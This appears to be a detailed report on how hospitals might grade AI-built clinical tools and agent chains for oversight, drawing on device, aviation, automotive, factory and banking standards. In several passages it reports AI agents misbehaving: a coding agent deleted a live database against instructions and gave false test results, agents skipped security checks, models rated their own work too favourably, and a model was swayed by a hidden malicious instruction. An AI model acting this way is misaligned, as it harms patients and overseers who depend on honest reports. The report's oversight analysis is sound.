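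Unlike a clinician's laptop, a stored library lists its tools, with descriptions and often earlier versions, so a hospital that requires its agents to keep such a library has the beginnings of a register.

### How many tools, and how faulty

The regulators' procedures also depend on there being few products. The health-technology developer evestel reports in *$2,800, 21 repos, 24 stars* that a year of building with AI cost $2,800 and produced 21 code repositories and three deployed platforms, or about $133 per repository. Many clinicians have problems too small or too specific to their ward to interest a software company. According to Healthy Debate (2025), introducing a records system can cost a large group of hospitals up to about $100 million, and the system may still not fit a particular workflow.

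Guides now teach clinicians to build their own tools. *Clinician-Led Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (Singh, Balavignesh and colleagues, 2026) sets out five levels of building for people who can't program and concludes that the necessary tools are ready for responsible deployment. That conclusion is optimistic, since the guide does not measure how safe the resulting apps are. Many projects never reach a patient, so the number of repositories overstates how many tools need attention.

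Several studies have measured faults in AI-written code, mostly faults in security:

| Source | What it tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Veracode, *2025 GenAI Code Security Report* | More than 100 models on 80 coding tasks that each allowed a secure or an insecure solution | 45% of the code samples contained a known type of security flaw |
| Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* | Agents on 200 feature requests from real projects | One agent, using Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working code for 61% of the requests, but code that was also secure for only 10.5% |
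| CodeRabbit, *State of AI vs Human Code Generation* (2025) | 470 pull requests, 320 of them written with AI | 10.8 issues per pull request with AI and 6.5 without |

None of these figures is a general defect rate. Zhao and colleagues chose requests on which human programmers had once introduced a security flaw, so their tasks were unusually likely to produce such flaws. CodeRabbit sells automated code review and Veracode sells security testing, and an issue flagged by CodeRabbit's product is not always a real fault. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and today's are much stronger, so a tool built now probably has fewer of these flaws.

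The dose calculator's fault would not appear in the security figures, because a program that leaves out the factor for women runs without errors and exposes no data. Security scans are worth running on any tool that handles patient records, but a clean result does not show whether the doses are right.

Faults may also recur across tools, because the same few models write so many of the tools. In 2025 Matt Palmer, who worked for a competitor, scanned 1,645 apps made with the app builder Lovable and found that 170 exposed data to outsiders. The common cause was missing or inadequate rules about who could read the database. This repetition is alarming, but it also helps reviewers find faults. If one calculator lacks the factor for women, other calculators from the same model are worth checking, and a reviewer can test them all with a single test patient.

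### When the builder also writes the tests

Even where device law lets makers check their own products, the tester is often someone other than the programmer. A coding agent, by contrast, may write the program, the tests and the report that the tests passed. If the agent omits the factor for women from the formula, it may well omit it from the expected answer too. The test then passes because both results are the same wrong number, 33.

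Test reports can be false. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that an agent from Replit, another app-building company, had deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, despite instructions to change nothing. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company moved to separate live databases from those used in development. Lemkin also reported that the agent had invented data and given false test results. False test results can be much harder to notice than a deleted database, and a hospital that relied on them might not find out until a patient was harmed.

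Asking a second model to check the first helps less than it seems to. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models and found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A second model might still catch the missing factor, which is in every textbook on the subject, but it is a less independent check than a second pharmacist.

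According to Innolitics, the FDA's discussion paper says the experts who judge a device's answers should be independent of both the device's maker and the developer of the underlying model, even when the "expert" is a language model. Arnold & Porter add that the agency is considering whether qualified outside organisations could run parts of the assessment. For a tool as small as the dose calculator, it may be enough for the expected answers to come from an independent source. Ten worked examples from a pharmacy textbook would expose the fault no matter who ran them.

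### Three tools that inform and a chain that acts

Grading tools one at a time also fails when an agent joins them together. Suppose a hospital pharmacist does a monthly review of patients with weak kidneys, using three small AI-built tools:

1. The *collector* copies each patient's age, sex, weight and latest creatinine into a table.
2. The *kidney chart* calculates clearance from the table and plots it.
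3. The *label finder* takes a drug and a clearance result, and writes down the dose on the drug's label for the pharmacist to consider at the review.

Each tool gathers or displays information for later use, so each one informs. A manager then asks an agent to keep repeat prescriptions up to date. Every night, the agent runs the three tools and saves the label finder's output in a folder from which the prescribing system imports changes, so patients get the new doses the next morning.

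| | Serious situation | Critical situation |
|---|---|---|
| Each tool alone (informs) | 1 + 2 − 2 = category I | 1 + 3 − 2 = category II |
| The chain (treats) | 3 + 2 − 2 = category III | 3 + 3 − 2 = category IV |

The chain is two categories above its parts, although nobody has changed their code. A strict grader might say that the label finder drives care and raise it by one category, but it would still be below the chain. Since IMDRF lets a module keep its own category inside a larger system, someone would have to grade the chain separately. Nobody has a reason to, because the chain is only a series of steps that the agent chose, and the agent may choose different steps next time.

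The chain can also go wrong when every part works. Take the woman of 80 who weighs 60 kg, and assume that this time the kidney chart includes the factor for women. The hospital's records hold weights in pounds, so the collector correctly copies 132. The kidney chart expects kilograms:

$$\frac{(140 - 80) \times 132}{72 \times 1.5} \times 0.85 \approx 62$$

The correct result is 28. Given 62, the label finder returns the full dose of enoxaparin, twice what she should have. All three tools would pass their own tests. At the monthly review, the pharmacist might have noticed "132" beside a small, frail patient and questioned it, but nobody sees the table in the nightly run.

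STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now*, an opinion piece, describes hand-offs between clinicians as the point "where safety often fails first" and calls for research on how AI should hand information to people. Here one program hands its output to another, and the receiving program is less likely than a person to check what the number means. Grading the whole path from output to clinical action, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants, would assign this chain the right level of oversight, but only if someone knew the whole path.

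### What the FDA asks about agents

In its August 2026 paper, the FDA asks separately about AI agents. One question is whether agents need extra evaluation or oversight because they act without supervision over many steps, use outside tools and leave fewer opportunities for human review, according to Arnold & Porter. Hall Render add that the agency also asks how chains of related actions should affect the standard a product has to meet. The paper proposes no separate framework for agents, according to Covington.

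Some agents would remain outside the FDA's authority. Hall Render lists care coordination, clinical documentation, patient outreach and workflow support as uses that may not be device functions. An agent is more likely to count as a device if it controls another medical device or takes clinically significant action. The prescribing chain takes such action at its last step. The message sorter is harder to classify because it looks like workflow support but can have clinical consequences.

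The paper's proposed tests would suit both examples. Innolitics list three abilities the agency would want to examine in an agent: planning within safe limits, recognising errors from its tools and stopping for a person's approval before an irreversible action. Another group of tests covers doses adjusted for weight and kidney function, unit conversions and implausible values. An agent that did well on both groups might query a weight of 132 kg in a frail patient, and it would stop for approval before changing her prescription.

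The FDA wants to test the final product as it will be set up for use, but an agent that writes new tools has no final setup. A test before release could show whether the agent usually checks its tools and asks before connecting them to a prescribing system, but it could not cover the tools the agent writes later. The agency's questions about monitoring may therefore matter more than those about testing before release. It asks whether it should accept more uncertainty at approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards, and whether other AI agents could do some of that monitoring. Hall Render note that the supervising agents would need evaluation too. Lenz is doubtful about trading uncertainty at approval for later monitoring, because the FDA's device centre has in practice been reluctant to accept this for other products.

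Under the American Medical Association's framework for agentic AI, such systems must earn clinical authority through evidence (Bruce, 2026, in *AMA*). Limiting what an agent decides is one way to reduce the evidence it needs. Innolitics describes UpDoc, a product the FDA cleared in December 2025, as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol. The pharmacy could copy that design by letting the agent collect the data and explain the result, while a fixed program that a pharmacist has checked calculates the dose and rejects any weight without a unit.

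## Grading a tool by whether its errors would be caught: aviation, cars, factories and banks

A dosing program that rejects any weight without a unit also protects patients from mistakes by the agent that collected the weight. IMDRF would have a grader count that safeguard only after grading the agent's tool. Engineers who build aircraft and cars instead start by asking whether a later step would catch errors made by the tools they use. If one reliably would, the tool may need no formal review.

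Their schemes cover software that helps people make or run something else. Many AI-built tools do this, such as a script that an agent writes to convert a file or test another script. Errors in such a tool matter only if they reach the finished product.

### Aviation: qualification levels

DO-178C is the main standard for software on board civil aircraft, and DO-330 is its companion for the tools developers use. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts them as one way to comply with American rules, though neither is law. Software gets a level based on the worst effect its failure could have on the aircraft: catastrophic at level A, hazardous at B, major at C, minor at D and none at E.

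A tool that takes over some of the developers' work may need *qualification*, which means documented evidence that it is dependable enough for the job. The decision takes four steps:

1. Does the tool remove, reduce or automate a step that DO-178C requires? If not, it needs no qualification.
2. Do people or other suitable tools verify its output in the way DO-178C prescribes? If so, it needs no qualification.
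3. Otherwise, which of three criteria describes the damage its errors could do?
   - *Criterion 1:* its output becomes part of the aircraft's software, so it could insert an error.
   - *Criterion 2:* it automates a check and could miss an error, and the team also relies on its result to skip or reduce some other step.
   - *Criterion 3:* it could miss an error, but the team skips nothing else because of it.
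4. What is the level of the aircraft's software? Together with the criterion, this gives the tool qualification level (TQL).

LDRA, which sells testing tools, reproduces the table. TQL-1 is the most demanding level and TQL-5 the least:

| | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 (could insert an error) | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2 (could miss an error, and the team skips another step) | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
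| Criterion 3 (could miss an error, and the team skips nothing else) | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A code generator turns an engineer's design model into source code. Because that code goes into the aircraft, the generator meets criterion 1, and for level A software it needs TQL-1. *Dissimilar tools* (Pothon, 2015) describes a cheaper arrangement, in which the team leaves that generator unqualified, builds a second one, and adds a checker that compares the two versions of the code. Only the first generator's code goes into the aircraft. The second generator and the checker can't introduce an error into that code, but they could miss one, so as a pair they meet criterion 3 and need only TQL-5.

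TQL-5 requires much less paperwork than TQL-1 because nobody has to produce records of how the tool was developed. The user writes down what the tool must do and shows that it does so in the setting where the team will run it. An AI-built checker might meet that requirement, but the higher levels require development records that a clinician working with a coding assistant is unlikely to have kept.

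With the cheaper arrangement, the team can claim credit only for the source code checks that the pair performs, and it can't cut back on software testing as it might with a qualified generator. Comparing two listings won't show whether the program runs fast enough or runs out of memory. Pothon adds that the requirements for the checker may be harder to write than those for a generator. This is one specialist's view, and an industry forum that discussed the subject could not agree on it.

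Criterion 2 is stricter than criterion 3 at levels A and B because DO-178C relies on several layers of checking. A team that drops one check because it relies on another has removed what Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215*, calls a filter. The message sorter is a fairly close analogy, since it automates triage and its result is the reason no nurse reads the messages it closes. Closing a message did not fit naturally on IMDRF's scale, but under the aviation criteria it counts as removing a check.

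### Cars: confidence levels

Part 8 of ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, has a similar procedure. The team rates each tool on two measures. *Tool impact* (TI) is whether a malfunction could introduce an error into a safety-related part of the car or fail to detect one. *Tool error detection* (TD) is how confident the team is that something would prevent or catch the malfunction.

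Analog Devices, a chipmaker, summarises the ratings. A tool is TI1 if the team can argue that it could have no such impact, and TI2 in every other case. Detection is TD1 for high confidence, TD2 for medium and TD3 for anything less. The two ratings give a tool confidence level (TCL):

| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

The numbering runs in the opposite direction from aviation's, so TCL1 is the lightest level and requires no qualification. Tools at TCL2 and TCL3 must be qualified, using methods that also depend on how dangerous a failure of the car's software would be.

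*What Is Code Generation?*, by the tool-qualification company Validas, gives the example of a generator that misreads a design model and produces wrong code for an airbag. The generator's impact is clearly TI2. If it reversed a comparison, the airbag would fire below a certain deceleration instead of above it. Engineers would almost certainly notice this if they ran the code through simulated crashes and compared the results with expected results they had written from the requirements. A team with tests this good for every kind of error could claim TD1, which would make the generator TCL1. If the only check is a colleague reading the code, TD2 and TCL2 seem more accurate. With no check, the generator is TD3 and TCL3.

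A tool that could kill someone can therefore escape qualification if the check after it is good enough. This condition is demanding because Validas' *What Is the Tool Confidence Level?* describes TCL1 as covering tools whose potential errors are *all* highly likely to be detected. For example, simulated crashes may expose a reversed comparison but miss a delay that occurs once in a thousand runs. The standard also doesn't define "high" numerically, and the team that chooses the rating saves work by choosing TD1.

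### Factories: whether failure could compromise safety

The FDA applies a similar idea to the software that manufacturers use to make medical devices, not the software in the devices. Manufacturers are legally required to validate this software. The FDA's current guidance, *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026), issued on 3 February, is non-binding but explains how much validation work the agency thinks is enough.

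A manufacturer first decides whether a function plays a part in production or the quality system. Company e-mail and accounting do not. It then considers whether a failure could cause a quality problem that "foreseeably compromises safety". The failure need not be likely, and the FDA's example is a power cut. A function that meets this description poses a *high process risk*:

| | High process risk | Not high process risk |
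|---|---|---|
| Effort should match | The harm the device could do to a patient or user | The disruption to production or the quality system |
| Typical function | Accepts or rejects products with little or no human review | Collects data for someone to review |
| Testing to consider | Scripted tests with written steps and expected results, perhaps with unscripted ones | Unscripted tests, such as exploring the program or guessing where it might fail |

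Two of the FDA's examples involve software that restocks a production line. In one, a qualified person checks the materials before use and should reject any that are wrong, so the process risk is not high. In the other, the software also checks the materials and no person does so before use, so the process risk is high.

IMDRF would object that the first grade depends on a check that a manager could later remove to save money. A hospital that grades tools this way should record the check beside the grade, so that whoever removes the check knows which tools to grade again.

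The FDA also gives an example of how little the lighter duty can involve. A manufacturer builds a spreadsheet that graphs records of products that failed to meet specifications, and separate inspections keep those products from release. A tester explores the main functions and finds that typing text into a numeric field produces an error. The manufacturer restricts the field to numbers, and the tester tries again. The record contains only the intended use, the reasoning about risk, what the tester tried, the fault and its repair, a conclusion, a name and a date. A hospital could use the same kind of record for many small AI-built tools.

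A hospital should be more careful with the FDA's list of functions that are generally not high-risk, because the list includes automating an existing calculation, which is what the dose calculator does. A factory usually has inspections after the calculation that could catch an error, but on a ward the next step may be an injection.

### Banks: inventories, tiers and a spreadsheet that halved a risk

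Bank staff have built their own tools for decades, mostly in spreadsheets. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US regulators jointly issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaced guidance from 2011. The new guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and ignoring it does not by itself lead to supervisory criticism.

Under the guidance, a model is a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to produce estimates. A bank commonly keeps an inventory of its models and judges each one's materiality by two factors. *Exposure* is how much business depends on the model's output, which a bank might measure by portfolio size. *Purpose* is what the bank uses the model for, and models that help meet regulatory requirements or manage financial risk rank higher. The regulators let each bank decide how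 many tiers of materiality to use.

For an immaterial model, the bank may only need to know that it exists and watch for changes that would make it material. A material model warrants rigorous validation, generally before first use. It also warrants "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by people with the expertise to find faults, enough independence to be objective and enough standing to get the faults corrected.

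At banks, a later check on a model's output does not lower the model's materiality or its tier. The tier determines how much independent checking the model needs. In this respect banks are closer to IMDRF than to the car industry.

JPMorgan Chase's trading losses of 2012 show what a spreadsheet can do in a bank that already has model reviewers. Its chief investment office lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives. It had been measuring its risk with a new model that ran on a series of Excel spreadsheets, with staff copying data by hand from one to the next. The bank's own task force reported in January 2013 that one spreadsheet divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates, when the modeller had meant to divide by their average. For a rate that rises from 100 to 110, the two calculations are

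$$\frac{10}{(100+110)/2} \approx 9.5\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{10}{100+110} \approx 4.8\%$$

The error probably halved the model's estimate of volatility, which made the office's positions look safer than they were. It did not cause the bad trades, and nobody can tell how much smaller the loss would have been with the right formula. The bank's review group had approved the model after limited testing and failed to catch the mistake, which was in one line of arithmetic.

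The 2026 guidance would count that risk model as a model, but it excludes "simple arithmetic calculations, such as those found within spreadsheets", and the faulty line was simple arithmetic. A bank that read the exclusion too literally could list the model in its inventory and overlook the spreadsheets that ran it. The regulators also exclude generative and agentic AI because it is new and changing fast, though they expect banks to work out suitable controls for whatever the guidance leaves out. A hospital should not copy the arithmetic exclusion, because the dose calculator's missing 0.85 is also arithmetic.

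### When a later check should count

The aviation, car and factory schemes rest on a simple calculation. An error reaches the product only if the tool makes it and the check then misses it:

$$P(\text{error gets through}) = P(\text{tool errs}) \times P(\text{check misses} \mid \text{tool errs})$$

As a hypothetical example, if a tool is wrong 5% of the time and the check misses 5% of its errors, one result in 400 is an uncaught error. The check's miss rate is the harder number to estimate, because it has to apply to the errors this particular tool makes. A check that misses 5% of errors in general might miss 60% of the errors this tool tends to make, in which case 3% of results would be uncaught errors, twelve times as many.

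A signature is poor evidence that a human check misses few errors. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, points out that recorded acceptance gives an output authority without making it correct. The radiologists who followed wrong suggestions on mammograms were qualified to reject them. Tan also cites a standard statistical result that can help a hospital decide how many errors to plant when it tests a check. If the check catches all of *n* independent test errors, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. A check that catches all of 30 planted errors could therefore still have a miss rate of about 10%, and it would have to catch all of about 300 to show that the rate is below 1%. The result holds only if the planted errors resemble the real ones and the check stays the same afterwards.

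Checking outputs can also take more time than examining the tool. Suppose a pharmacist takes two minutes to verify each dose by hand, and an outside reviewer would need eight hours to examine the calculator. After 240 doses, the pharmacist has spent as much time as the reviewer would have. Relying on a later check therefore makes most sense for a tool that runs rarely or whose output a program can check automatically. Coding teams already face this problem: one developer interviewed for *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) estimated that reviewing an AI-written implementation by hand takes three to four times as long as generating it. A team under that pressure may keep the review step in its official process but shorten it in practice.

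A check can also fail because it shares the tool's faults. Pothon quotes DO-330's advice on avoiding common causes of error when a qualified tool checks an unqualified one. Separate people can develop the two tools in separate projects, or the checker can use a different technical method, as someone might check a sum by subtraction. Pothon would also rule out shared software libraries, and doubts that two tools in the same programming language are different enough, since they may depend on the same compiler.

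In the prescribing chain, the collector copied a weight of 132 pounds and the kidney chart treated it as kilograms. A second kidney calculator, written by another company in another language, would give the same wrong clearance of 62 if it read the same table. A program that took the weight and its unit directly from the ward's scale would expose the mistake. Writing the second program separately also doesn't help if both programs implement the same incomplete requirement, because, as Tan notes, a checker can be perfectly accurate against a specification that leaves out part of what people need.

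### When an AI model does the checking

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (Zietsman, 2026) argues that using AI to check AI-built tools, the obvious approach when there are thousands of them, is circular unless there is an external specification to check against. The model that writes the code and the model that reviews it learned from similar data, and without a specification the reviewer can only compare the code with itself, not with what somebody wanted. Zietsman's experiments are small and contrived, but the argument fits the earlier evidence that models often make the same mistakes. Tan cites research that these mistakes become more alike as models improve, which would make a second model's review less useful over time.

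*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. Sion and April planted 46 faults in three small services and compared the building agent's tests with those of a verifier that started in a fresh session, without the builder's conversation. The fresh verifier caught significantly more of the faults. It also pointed out ambiguities in the specification, though it occasionally expected the wrong answer. Using a model from a different provider as the verifier did not improve the results.

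That last finding doesn't establish that a fresh session of the same model is independent enough. The builder's programs were correct, but its tests missed subtle interactions. The researchers had planted the faults, so none came from the model misunderstanding the task. A fresh session probably helps with tests that the builder forgot to write, but it may share the builder's misunderstandings.

A second session should therefore count as better testing by the builder, but it should not qualify the tool for lighter oversight as an independent check would. An independent check needs correct answers from a source other than the model, such as the textbook examples suggested earlier or results from a calculator pharmacists already trust.

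Sion and April also propose rules for keeping the verifier separate from the builder. The verifier should write its first tests before seeing the code, and the builder's own software should not be able to start, configure or stop it. It should show the builder a failing case without revealing the test or repairing the code, because a builder that can see the tests may write code that passes them and does little else. A human approves in advance what the verifier must demonstrate, and decides at the end whether the evidence is good enough. The experiment tested only part of this plan, since the verifiers worked directly from the specification and nobody drew up the advance agreement.

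### Coding assistants under the existing standards

Under the aviation criteria, a coding agent that writes flight software is a criterion 1 tool, because its output goes into the aircraft. Qualifying it looks very hard. According to workshop slides from ELISA (2026), a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, AI output is probabilistic while the qualification process is designed for predictable tools, so a human has to stay in the loop until the standard changes. But DO-178C already lets a team use an unqualified tool if it verifies everything the tool produces. A team can therefore have an agent write the code today, but the agent's speed won't shorten the verification.

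An agent might also write the checking tools. FAS, an aviation forum that answers questions about these standards, says that tools used to build a TQL-1 to TQL-4 tool need qualification if nobody verifies the output of those building tools. The rule doesn't mention TQL-5, so an agent could apparently write a TQL-5 checker without being qualified, as long as the user showed that the checker worked. But if the same agent had also written the code being checked, the team would struggle to show that the code and the checker had no faults in common.

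*Generation and Verification* (2026) describes a coding assistant whose checks for automotive rules are also available as a separate tool that developers can run at any time. Most coding agents run checks internally and control when they run. With a separate tool, developers don't have to trust the agent's report that it ran the checks. However, the agent uses the same rules internally, so a mistake that the rules don't cover would get through both times.

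Tan went further and ran a complete engineering job, the structural analysis of a section of aircraft wing spar, divided into 17 units of work. Tan decided in advance whether each unit would use AI, what check its output had to pass and what would happen if it failed. An AI-written program for the spar's geometry passed all 23 automatic checks at the first attempt. Established software without AI calculated the stresses. They were comfortably low, but the evidence that the calculation had settled on a stable answer was too weak, so under the preset rules the result went to an engineer instead of passing.

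This was one job, run by the method's author, and Tan does not claim that it proves the spar safe or the work faster. The method's third outcome, between pass and fail, is the feature that would transfer most easily to other tools. A dose calculator, for example, could show no dose and send the case to a pharmacist if a patient's weight has no unit or has doubled since the last visit.

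## Setting the line for agent-built tools: criteria, procedure and worked cases

Medical regulators grade software by the harm a wrong answer could do, while engineers grade their tools by whether a later step would catch the error. A hospital deciding which AI-built tools to review needs both methods, as well as facts that neither group had much reason to collect, such as what an agent has permission to change. Since 2025, researchers, companies and public bodies have published schemes for AI-built tools and for the agents that make them. None is ready for a hospital to adopt whole, but together they contain most parts of a workable procedure.

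### Published proposals

The closest match is a framework for clinicians who build software by prompting a model without reading the code, a practice known as vibe coding. Alqheedan and Alzughaibi (2026), in *The VIBE-HI framework*, ask four questions about each tool:

- Does it handle identifiable patient data?
- Does its output inform a treatment decision?
- Can the clinician verify the output independently?
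- Does it affect one person or a whole institution?

The worst answer sets the tool's tier, which runs from Green through Yellow and Orange to Red. A tool that handles patient data is at least Orange, and at Orange a software engineer has to develop it with the clinician. If clinicians might act on the tool's treatment advice without verifying it, the tool is Red, and an engineering team writes the code from the clinician's requirements. The message sorter would be Red, the dose calculator Orange or Red, and the rota script Green or Yellow.

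Oddly, none of the four questions covers how badly a wrong output could hurt someone. A calculator for hay-fever tablets and one for chemotherapy would fall in the same tier if both used patient data and clinicians could verify both. Alqheedan and Alzughaibi acknowledge that nobody has tested the framework or measured how often two graders agree.

*Vibe coding for clinicians* (Ong, Livingstone and colleagues, 2026) bases its tiers on who will use a tool and for what. A tool that a clinician builds for personal use, with no patient data and no bearing on clinical decisions, needs only the clinician's own testing and brief documentation. For a team's administrative tool, a second person should review the logic, a named person should maintain it and the IT department should know about it. The paper's example is a scheduling tool, so the rota script belongs in this tier. The paper also warns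 clinicians without technical help against vibe coding anything whose failure could harm a patient.

Other schemes grade agents. In *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) score an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including its autonomy, its reach and whether anyone can undo its actions. A single 3 puts the agent in the highest of three tiers, so that low scores on other dimensions cannot offset a serious risk. Of the seven typical agents they classified, four were high-risk and three medium. One of the medium agents was a code-completion tool that only suggests text, although their table of deployment models gives low as the expected tier for such a tool.

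A scheme that leaves its lowest tier empty gives a hospital little help in choosing what to review. The number of dimensions is part of the cause. If each had a 10% chance of scoring 3, independently of the others, the share of agents in the top tier would be

$$1 - 0.9^{12} \approx 72\%$$

With four dimensions, the share would be 34%. In practice the dimensions overlap, so the shares would be lower, but each extra dimension still gives an agent another way to reach the top tier.

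Singapore's IMDA, the government authority for digital technology and media, describes a simpler scheme in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. Dayos, an automation company, uses an agent for internal IT requests. The company scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60% of requests alone, such as password resets, and a reviewer regularly audits a sample. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. The agent does not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos saved a lot of work by grading types of request instead of each request individually, and a hospital could do the same with types of tool. IMDA gives no error rates for the three groups, so it is hard to tell whether Dayos drew the lines well.

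Maryland's state government has binding rules for its staff. *AI Governance Card* (Abiola and Maffeo, 2026) classes coding assistants as limited-risk, or high-risk if staff give them sensitive files or let them run commands without explicit approval. Colleagues must review any significant code that an assistant writes. Agencies must also record their use of assistants in a state inventory, though they could apparently do so without listing the tools the assistants build.

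Researchers have also designed shared libraries of tools and agents. *AgentHub* (2025) proposes an open registry with some vetting of high-impact agents and a way to revoke unsafe ones. *Open, Reliable, and Collective* (2026) describes OpenTools, in which each tool has a card listing its origin, limits and known risks. Automatic scanners inspect a new tool without running it, and a person makes the final decision on whether to accept it. Both designs depend on someone submitting the tool, but the message sorter's agent wrote its program for its own use and did not submit it.

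### Six criteria

A hospital can cover most of what these schemes and the older ones measure with six criteria:

| Criterion | Question for the grader | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | How badly could a wrong output hurt someone? | IMDRF's scale for the patient's situation |
| Role | Does the output inform, drive or act? | IMDRF's scale for significance, and the FDA's levels for software that takes action |
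| Detection | Would anyone catch an error before it took effect? | Tool qualification in aviation and cars |
| Reach | Who uses the tool: the builder, a team or the public? | Ong and colleagues; Alqheedan and Alzughaibi |
| Permissions and reversibility | What can the tool change, and could someone undo it? | IMDA; Abiola and Maffeo |
| Change after review | Could the tool change without anyone noticing? | IMDRF's N81 |

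Every criterion has a precedent, but the procedure below, which combines the criteria into tiers and attaches duties, is new and untested. A hospital should start with the procedure's numbers and expect to adjust them.

Permissions should count for more with AI-built tools than they did in device law. The hospital's own systems determine which records a tool can open or alter, so neither a builder nor an agent can change its permissions by rewording a form. Permissions also help with grading tools that have no single purpose. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) points out that a narrow tool, such as one that transfers cryptocurrency, has a clear risk profile, while a general-purpose tool is harder to govern. A tool that can run any command has no typical use to assess, so the grader should assume it will do the most harmful thing its permissions allow.

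### The procedure

**Step 1: Purpose and permissions.** The builder records who will use the tool and what they will do with its output. The hospital's systems show which permissions the tool actually has. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) recommends a similar record of the permissions, network connections and software dependencies of each tool that agents store and reuse. If the stated purpose and the permissions conflict, the grader goes by the permissions, so a "reading aid" that can edit prescriptions is graded as a tool that edits prescriptions.

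**Step 2: grade severity by role.** Role scores 1 if the output informs, 2 if it drives a decision and 3 if the tool acts or people follow its answer at once. Severity scores 1 for minor harm, 2 for serious and 3 for critical, and includes harm from exposing private data. With *a* for role and *b* for severity, the starting tier comes from the same formula that reproduces IMDRF's table:

$$\text{tier} = \max(1,\; a + b - 2)$$

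**Step 3: raise the tier for each aggravating factor.** If the severity is serious or critical, the tier rises by one, up to a maximum of 4, for each of these:

- The tool informs or drives, and nobody has shown that its users catch its errors.
- People outside the builder's team use it.
- It can do something that is hard to undo.
- Its code, or an AI model it calls, can change without a new grading.

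The detection factor does not apply to tools that act, because their role score already reflects the lack of a check. None of the factors applies when severity is minor, much as IMDRF's lay-user rule applies only in serious situations. Without that limit, a script that an agent wrote to rename its own files could end up in the same tier as the message sorter.

**Step 4: assign the duty.** Each tier adds to the duties of the tiers below it:

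| Tier | Added duty |
|---|---|
| 1 | Registration, with an owner, a purpose and a list of permissions |
| 2 | A documented self-declaration, with tests whose expected answers come from outside the model |
| 3 | Independent review before anyone but the builder relies on the tool |
| 4 | Approval before any use, by someone with the authority to refuse, and required monitoring afterwards |

These are the hospital's own duties and do not replace legal ones, such as the European conditions for in-house devices.

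**Step 5: list the events that reopen the grading.** They should include:

- a change to the code or to a model the tool calls;
- a new permission or a new group of users;
- another tool or agent starting to use the output;
- the removal of a check that the grade relied on;
- the owner's departure;
- an error that reaches a patient.

A hospital needs a technical way to notice changes to a tool's code. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes how users' approval of an agent's skill (a stored set of instructions and code) applies to the skill's identity rather than a particular version, so the skill stays approved after someone edits it. To prevent this, the register could store a hash, a short code calculated from the tool's files that changes if even one character in them changes. The hospital's systems would then run only the version whose hash matches. The hash will not change when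 a company updates the AI model behind the tool, so the register also needs to record the model's version.

### Grading chains as a whole

Liu and colleagues assign a multi-agent system the highest tier held by any of its agents. This rule would miss the danger in the nightly prescribing chain, where each tool on its own only informs. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also lists the hazard of individually safe tools becoming dangerous in combination.

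The concern has some experimental support. *Your Agent May Misevolve* reports an average overall unsafe rate of 65.5% in tests of tool-making agents. The tool itself was vulnerable in only 24% to 48% of cases, depending on the set-up. In others, the tool was secure but the agent skipped a security check when using it, a problem that reviewing each tool on its own would have missed. The tests used 2025 agents, so the rates are probably out of date.

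A grader should therefore treat a chain as one tool. Its role is that of its last step, its permissions are everything its parts can do, and its severity is the worst outcome at the end. Here is how the procedure grades the examples, assuming that the hospital has locked the code of every tool except the sorter and the chain:

| Tool | Severity | Role | Starting tier | Raised for | Final tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
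| Rota script | 1 | 2 | 1 | – | 1 |
| Kidney chart, alone | 2 | 1 | 1 | Unproven detection | 2 |
| Dose calculator, on the wards | 2 | 2 | 2 | Unproven detection | 3 |
| Dose calculator, on a public page | 2 | 2 | 2 | Unproven detection; outside users | 4 |
| Prescribing chain | 2 | 3 | 3 | Hard to undo; steps can change | 4 |
| Message sorter | 3 | 3 | 4 | Already at the maximum | 4 |

The rota script's grade depends on the ward that uses it. A manager in intensive care, where a missing nurse could lead to a patient's death, might rate the severity as serious. The script would then start in tier 2 and move up to tier 3 unless someone showed that the staff notice gaps in the rota.

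A builder can also lower a tool's tier by changing the tool. If a nurse had to confirm its sorting, the message sorter would drive instead of act and would start in tier 3. To keep it there, the clinic would have to lock the code and plant wrongly sorted messages to show that nurses catch them. This takes more effort than describing the tool with a milder verb, but it makes the sorter safer.

### Who does the grading

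The person or agent building the tool can supply most of the facts, and a short fixed program can then calculate the tier. The main judgements left are severity and role. Someone who did not build the tool should confirm both for every tool in tiers 3 and 4, and for a sample in the lower tiers.

The agent that builds a tool should not be the only one to grade it, even if it is not trying to avoid review. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models and found that they often rated their own actions as safer and more correct than they rated the same actions in a new conversation. In one experiment, models rated code they had written to fix software faults. A working fix scored higher than a failed one 99% of the time when they rated the code in a new conversation, but 89% of the time when they rated it in the same response in which they wrote it. In another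 setting, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve code written under the influence of a malicious instruction hidden in its source material.

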